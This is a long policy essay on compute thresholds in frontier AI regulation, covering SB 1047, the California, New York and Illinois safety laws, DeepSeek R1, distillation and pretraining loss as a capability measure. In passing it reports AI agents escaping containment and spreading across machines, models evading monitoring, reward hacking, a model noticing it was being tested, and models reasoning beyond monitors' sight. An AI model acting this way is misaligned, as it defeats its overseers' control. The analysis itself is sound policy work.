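Studies of other industries give some idea of how regulation affects new firms. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to study the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of consumer demand and developers' decisions to enter the market, they calculated that the law would reduce app use by about a third in the long run.

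This is strong evidence that a broad rule can deter small developers. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the data-protection law applies to developers of any size that handle Europeans' personal data, including someone who makes a free app at home. A law that exempted every app costing less than $100 million to build would have applied to almost none of these developers. The study is more relevant to proposals that would cover all AI models or set a threshold low enough to include small firms.

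Regulatory approval also creates a problem for firms that try something new. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared how long the FDA took to approve different companies' versions of the same kind of high-risk medical device. The first company to seek approval waited about 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer than those that followed. Stern estimated that this delay would add at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if they were less able to afford the wait.

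Technical novelty explained little of the extra time. Approvals became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines for that kind of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator wanted. The comparison applies most directly to a licensing scheme for AI, under which the first developer of a new type of model might wait while officials decided how to test it. SB 1047 required no approval, but its undefined legal standards could have had a similar but milder effect.

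### Incumbents and newcomers

Opponents of AI rules often argue that the rules protect incumbents, the companies that already lead a market. One reason is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In The Future Society's figures, compliance takes a share of investment about 19 times larger at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that large companies already employ lawyers, while start-ups have to hire expensive outside firms. A rule without a threshold would therefore favour incumbents even if nobody intended it to.

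The claim that SB 1047 favoured the largest AI companies is harder to believe. Google, Meta and OpenAI all criticised the bill, and Transformer infers that this was because it was aimed at them. Their opposition is good evidence that they expected the bill to burden them. It does not prove that the bill would have helped their smaller competitors, because a rule can burden a large company and still burden a newcomer more. Anthropic's case is also ambiguous, because it already had the kind of safety protocol the bill required and a rival without one would have had more to do. The same suspicion underlies the newer charge that AI companies favour testing rules that suit themselves.

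The bill's liability rules would have given incumbents a subtler advantage. Because courts could compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, the practices of the leading companies would have helped to define reasonable care. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method would have had to defend it in court, and the leading companies might have had little reason to exceed the common standard. Even without lobbying, this could have become a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. The bill guarded against the more familiar form by barring members of its board from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

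The bill would have burdened companies able to spend $100 million on one model, which includes some start-ups but no small firms. Supporters' claim that a high threshold burdens only incumbents is therefore not quite right either. xAI crossed 10^26 FLOP with Grok-3 less than two years after Musk founded it. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. None was from Anthropic, which had expected SB 1047 to apply to it. The threshold would thus have covered a very rich newcomer and, on those estimates, missed several established companies.

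### The incentive to stay just below the threshold

Any fixed threshold gives companies close to it a reason to stay below it. A developer planning a $101 million training run could have avoided the $2.9 million package and the risk of a lawsuit by cutting its compute by about 1 per cent, and its model would have been almost as capable. A developer planning a $200 million run would have had to give up half its compute, and the loss of capability would probably have cost it more than the tests.

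Setting part of the threshold in dollars made it easier to avoid, because developers could estimate the market price of computing themselves. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour to rent, which they describe as rather optimistic. A run of 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP would cost $84 million at that price and be exempt, but at $2.50 an hour it would cost about $117 million and be covered. The bill required a reasonable estimate, and either price might have qualified.

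*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the same temptation under the EU's AI Act, where high compliance costs encourage companies to avoid as many duties as they can, while heavy fines encourage them to obey the letter of the law. The paper calls the result "avoision", following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

A legislature can weaken the incentive to stay just below the threshold by using compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. If crossing the threshold required only a $300,000 initial test, a company would save little by staying below it, and a model that did badly on the test would get closer scrutiny whatever its exact size. The state laws that later passed used the developer's revenue as a criterion instead of the cost of the training run, and a company is unlikely to reduce its revenue to avoid a safety rule. But the laws kept the threshold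 of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can still escape some of the duties they impose by training with slightly less compute.

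## The state laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same senator. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but largely lets them decide what to promise.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced its text with language close to California's. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. CSIS compared these laws with other state bills and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had passed.

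### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions, as does the engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that one chamber sent to the other).

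A developer that crosses only the compute threshold has light duties. With each new frontier model, it must publish a short report giving the release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar facts, but the report need not include test results. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers.

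A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its models internally. Its release reports must summarise the risk assessments and their results. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

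The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

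The revenue test matters only for a company that has crossed the compute threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP has the lighter duties, while a company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest run used 9 x 10^25 FLOP has no duties. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

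California's legislators added the revenue test in July 2025, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy Committee (2025). They later raised it to $500 million. New York originally used training costs instead, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a version that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Replacing training costs with revenue helps new companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little. Such a company could train the world's most powerful model and not have to publish any test results until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

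The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
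| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the laws requires a government test before release. A developer may publish its report on the day the model comes out, and no official has to read it first. New York and Illinois come closest to a licence, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statutes list only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts as contents of that statement, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the act does not give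 it power to test a model or block a release.

### Outside audits in the three laws

In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy Committee amended SB 53 to require yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had removed the requirement by September. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the removal among several concessions to opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, according to CSIS, the first version of RAISE contained a similar requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition. Both laws now require large frontier developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but a developer can comply by reporting that they were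 not involved.

Illinois kept the requirement and became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the part of the act on safety frameworks, release reports and honest statements. The auditor does not have to evaluate a model, although CSIS discusses the audits under the heading of third-party model evaluations.

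Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons and hold back any that scores above a certain level. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, whether the right people reviewed the result before release, and whether the published summary matched the internal records. The auditor would not have to repeat the test or decide whether the level was low enough. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict framework, although it would still have to address all ten subjects.

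The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, and explain any material deviations and how to correct them. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that has weakened financial auditing. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and not copied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the engrossed text, state officials are also entitled only to the redacted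 copy, so they have to rely heavily on a firm that the developer hired.

An annual audit can also come too late to prevent a dangerous release. A company could release a model in February and replace it in November, and the auditor might not examine either until December. The prospect of an audit may still make staff more careful, because skipping a promised test would leave gaps in the records.

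Cost is a weak reason to leave audits out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason for delay. Illinois gave the industry about 18 months to prepare, while California's draft had allowed more than four years.

### Who is above the threshold

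According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public estimates of May 2026 included three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. A year earlier it had projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, so the public count has grown much more slowly than expected.

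CSIS concludes that in practice the revenue and compute tests cover only xAI and OpenAI. The evidence does not support that much certainty, because companies rarely publish their training compute and the legal definitions depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, even if it never releases the model. The count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from scores on its answers). A model that took 7 x 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and 4 x 10^25 in later stages is above the threshold, but an outside estimate based only on pretraining would put it below.

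Other parts of the definitions also narrow the laws. Most duties apply to individual frontier models, so a covered company does not have to publish a release report for a model below 10^26, however capable it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models below that figure. A frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing itself, so a start-up that adapts someone else's very large model with a little further training appears to be exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The laws are therefore very easy on start-ups, and easier than the EU's one-third rule on firms that modify models.

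Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the statutes do not explain whether to count synthetic data or abandoned runs. They also do not require a developer to publish its total. If a company decides that its model used 9.5 x 10^25 FLOP and publishes nothing, outsiders have no figure to check. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2027, these lists should show which companies accept that the heavier duties apply to them.

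Many companies behave as if they were covered, whatever their exact totals. California's legislature found that publishing a safety framework was already an industry practice among the major developers before SB 53 required it, and Anthropic supported the bill. In a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which is not among the three models in Epoch AI's count, OpenAI said it complies with SB 53. Compliance takes little extra work for a company that already has a framework and must meet similar duties in Europe above 10^25 FLOP.

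But a company that is not a frontier developer can stop complying at any time, and the attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53 for breaking its promises. Companies with weaker safety practices are the least likely to comply voluntarily. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, although CAISI's tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models.

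### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law required little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

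The dispute illustrates a weakness of enforcing promises that companies write themselves. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law encourages companies to write vague ones. A developer that changes its framework also has up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and it may release the model before then. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined, although fines for several violations could add up.

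California's largest case against an AI developer so far concerns testing before release. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

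The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes. These general laws, written long before frontier AI, let the state ask for a court order as well as money, while SB 53's own remedy for a breach of its safety duties is a limited fine.

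SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. If an incident injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, it must be reported only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents did defeat OpenAI's containment. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that they exploited an unknown flaw and moved between machines until they found one with internet access. It is arguable whether that was deception in the legal sense. New York and Illinois have shorter reporting deadlines but use the same definition, so the same doubt applies there. Safety regulators most need to hear about incidents like this one, which revealed a containment failure before anyone was hurt.

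*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, reviewed SB 53 in November. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence while nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The study calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. It advises California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The study is informed but not detached, since one of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

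Its advice on verification addresses the weakest part of the statute. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. The office's first public summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is not due before January 2027, so there is little official evidence yet about whether the reporting works.

Ziosi also counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. Under SB 53, the department should keep the frontier model definition aimed at models at the frontier. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.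 A company can estimate training compute before it starts training, but the figure is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers have to disclose it.

The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power in September 2025, so changing the 10^26 threshold would take a new act of the legislature.

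## Capable models trained below the thresholds

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump rescinded Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and let anyone download its weights. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available, on mathematics and programming tests. Yet R1's training compute was well below both the European threshold and the American one in Biden's order.

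### DeepSeek-R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it had released a few weeks earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard approximation gives 6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13), or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

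This was the rental price of the final training run for V3, though many people took it for the cost of creating R1. The technical report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that further training at $294,000, about 5 per cent of the V3 figure. An essay by Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind gives a higher estimate for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, of a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. On either estimate, the total training compute is about 4 x 10^24 FLOP or less.

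The missing research costs make little difference to the legal position, because the European Commission's guidelines also leave out exploratory research and failed experiments. But they matter a good deal to who could have built R1. A start-up with $6 million and no experienced research team could not have repeated the work. R1 is therefore good evidence that a highly capable model can stay below a compute threshold, but not that small companies can easily train one.

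### How ability rises faster than the count

When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could then follow progress by tracking chips and energy. Several techniques have since weakened the connection between compute and ability.

Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model more capable with little extra compute. A developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition before this training and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent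 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, but Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same extra compute for more pretraining.

This problem could shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI reports that this compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. As it becomes a large share of total training compute, any count that includes post-training will rise with it. But the count would still weight every FLOP equally, even though some add far more ability than others.

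Distillation is harder to fix by counting more of the compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. Each example therefore carries more information than in ordinary pretraining, where a model learns only which token came next. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers also simply train a student on text the teacher has written. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to turn open models from Alibaba and Meta into six smaller reasoning models. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, one training pass through them with the largest student, which has 70 billion parameters, would have taken about 3.4 x 10^21 FLOP, or a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

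Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training material for its phi-4 model, and generating that material accounted for about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute. The EU counts this compute, with exceptions, but the American order of 2023 did not. Epoch AI points out that models now also filter data, score answers and build practice environments for other models, and that the rules cover little of this work.

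The last technique is to let a trained model write a longer chain of reasoning, try a problem many times or use tools such as a web browser. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can, within limits, make up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost between $1 and $10. That would be too expensive for a company with millions of customers, but somebody who needs a single working cyberattack could afford it.

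Pistillo and Villalobos treat these techniques as legal loopholes and propose to close them by adjusting the count:

- Fine-tuning would count once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute.
- For a model built by distillation or similar reuse, regulators would allow for a saving of up to about ten times. A student trained with 2 x 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 x 10^25.
- For a model made by enlarging a smaller trained one, they would allow for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent.
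- Regulators would also take account of unusually heavy computation at the time of use.

R1 exposes a weakness in the fine-tuning rule. If DeepSeek's cost figures are a fair guide to compute, the training that turned V3 into a leading reasoning model took only 5 per cent as much as the original training and would not have counted. The 15 per cent line came from evidence about older kinds of fine-tuning, which adjusted a model's abilities more than they extended them. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of their savings estimates come from experiments not designed for this purpose. Developers also combine the techniques, and little is known about how the gains interact. Multipliers would make the count a better guide to ability but would remove its main attraction, which is that two people with the same records get the same answer.

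### A sixfold gain each year

Even if developers used none of these methods to avoid a rule, the compute needed for a given ability would keep falling as training improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. Comparing models over many years is difficult because benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

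score = σ(α x (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. On this common scale, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

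The compute needed after t years is then the original amount divided by 6^t. The table applies this to a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP, with costs at the $70 million that Heim and Koessler gave for a run of that size in 2024:

| Years later | FLOP needed | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 x 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 x 10^25 | $12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 x 10^24 | $1.9 million |
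| 3 | 4.6 x 10^23 | $0.3 million |

A developer could therefore reproduce the capability below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. On this trend, a model that only just qualified under the American order in October 2023 would be matched three years later by one that cost a small fraction as much.

The decline may be slower for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A small-scale experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, is consistent with this. They trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.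 If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiment left out post-training and the private methods of the leading companies, so it doesn't contradict the sixfold estimate. But it suggests that the companies already training large models receive most of the benefit first.

Even a low estimate of the rate matters to a legislator. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in just over two years, about as long as some of these laws took to pass and come into force.

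### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute most leading models used. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Anthropic confirmed on social media that the 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

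Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, also reports a prediction that a developer may be able to remain at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

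The disclosure points to a gap in the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Because the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, the largest may have exceeded 10^26 operations. If none did, and Anthropic is not training one that will, the laws do not apply to the company. Even if one did, the laws do not require a release report for the smaller models, including those that advanced the frontier.

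Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers read these figures because it wants them to change the threshold. But the admission also gives competitors useful information and weakens any claim that Anthropic's lead depends on scale, so there is little reason to think the company understated its compute.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

If better algorithms produce more ability from the same compute, a regulator might measure the result of pretraining instead of the compute that went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. To calculate it, a tester gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

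loss = −(average of ln p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and published figures often call the loss "log-perplexity". OpenAI measured its models' loss on a private sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40 to 47 per cent. A seemingly tiny difference in loss can therefore accompany a very large difference in what a model can do.

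Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits are a voluntary way to slow development, but governments could also use loss to decide which models to test. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which the amount of training compute does not. It also does not reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, well before release.

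Pretraining loss can also give warning of sudden progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, so at the recent rate the company would reach that range in February or March 2027.

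Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it misses everything that happens after pretraining. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
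| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can only be compared within a company. A rule covering OpenAI models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

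Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate a model's loss. A company could change how it ends pretraining, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss with no effect on the finished product. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so the company would give up almost nothing. To make a model look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

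Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A flaw in how one training exercise awards points can teach a model to pursue the score by bad means, and Anthropic runs thousands of these exercises. Four Claude models that went through similar post-training did better on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour as the pretrained model got stronger, scoring 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better). This evidence is thin, because there are only four models and the one with the best score was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI has found that lower loss also carries a danger, because models can then do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

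That last dispute matters more for a limit on development than for a testing rule, because a company might redesign its training to avoid a months-long pause but has much less reason to do so to avoid a test. The threshold's failure to account for post-training is a serious defect in both cases.

To estimate how much models improve without a reduction in loss, Ivanov fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts each model's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent) continued with loss held constant. He concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to closed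 models, which he regards as far from certain. The share of progress that continues might well be higher under a real cap, because developers would move their effort into post-training.

A fixed loss threshold for testing would also go out of date. It would require a secret set of test text, held by someone other than the developer, and a way to adjust for differences in how companies split text into tokens. A regulator could reasonably add a loss threshold to a compute threshold to catch models that are unusually good for their size, but it should not rely on loss alone.

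### Lower thresholds and company-wide measures

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, according to 机器之心. Lowering it from 10^26 would offset about 15 months of progress at a sixfold annual gain, after which legislators would have to lower the threshold again. Each reduction also brings in cheaper training runs. A 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, and the $2.9 million package of tests and paperwork worked out for SB 1047 would add 41 per cent to that. A lower threshold is therefore practical only if small companies have lighter duties, as they do under the revenue test in the state laws.

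Regulators could instead look at the company rather than the training run. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly because this avoids arguments over which computation counts. Kaplan's figures strengthen the case. A company can train a leading model in a fairly small run because it has already spent heavily on experiments, synthetic data and larger models, and its total spending would include all of these.

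Someone would still have to define the total. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt this for a different purpose, limiting how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They would exclude some safety research and product work, but count doubtful cases, since companies would otherwise relabel their research. The simplest definition they mention, which counts everything an AI company does, would probably be good enough for a testing rule. Companies would benefit from every exclusion under a limit on research, but a testing rule only has to distinguish companies that spend billions from those that spend a few million.

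A spending threshold works best for choosing which companies must test their models. Each of those companies would then have to run a short set of tests on every substantially new model. Regulators cannot use a spending threshold to decide which of a company's models need testing, and a large developer may release dozens of small updates a year. The threshold would also miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model from another developer's model.

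This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, which Epoch AI also defends. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 is too high for this purpose because it misses models at the frontier, but the disclosure does not refute the idea itself.

A workable scheme might start with any developer that has spent more than, say, $500 million on AI computing in a year, plus any model above 10^25 FLOP from anyone else. Those developers would run inexpensive automated tests of biological and cyber abilities. Only models that did well would go on to weeks of examination by experts. The capability index could help at the second stage, but it should not replace tests of specific dangers, because a model that was mediocre in general but excellent at virology would have an unremarkable score. Ho and colleagues found such unevenness in Claude models, which did better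 on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images.

Somebody would have to keep the automated tests up to date and protect them against developers who train their models to do badly on them. The US government has gone furthest towards a capability threshold of this kind, with a classified cyber benchmark. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to cheat, but it also prevents companies from knowing in advance whether the rule applies to them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also track how much of the work of building new models AI does itself and whether monitoring is improving, neither of which can be determined from a single model's score.

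### What a national test can do about open weights

Open-weight models limit all of these schemes, because nobody can recall downloaded weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. Users can also train the model in new skills, or use far more computation on each answer than its developer planned. Testers therefore have to test an open-weight model before release and assume that every safeguard will fail.

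A government can require testing before release only from developers it has power over. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and most come from China, where the standard safety assessment does not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks. An American agency could block an American model because it helps people attack power grids, and a Chinese company could publish the weights of an equally capable one later the same year. The agency could forbid American companies to host the Chinese model, but a criminal could run it on rented or stolen machines.

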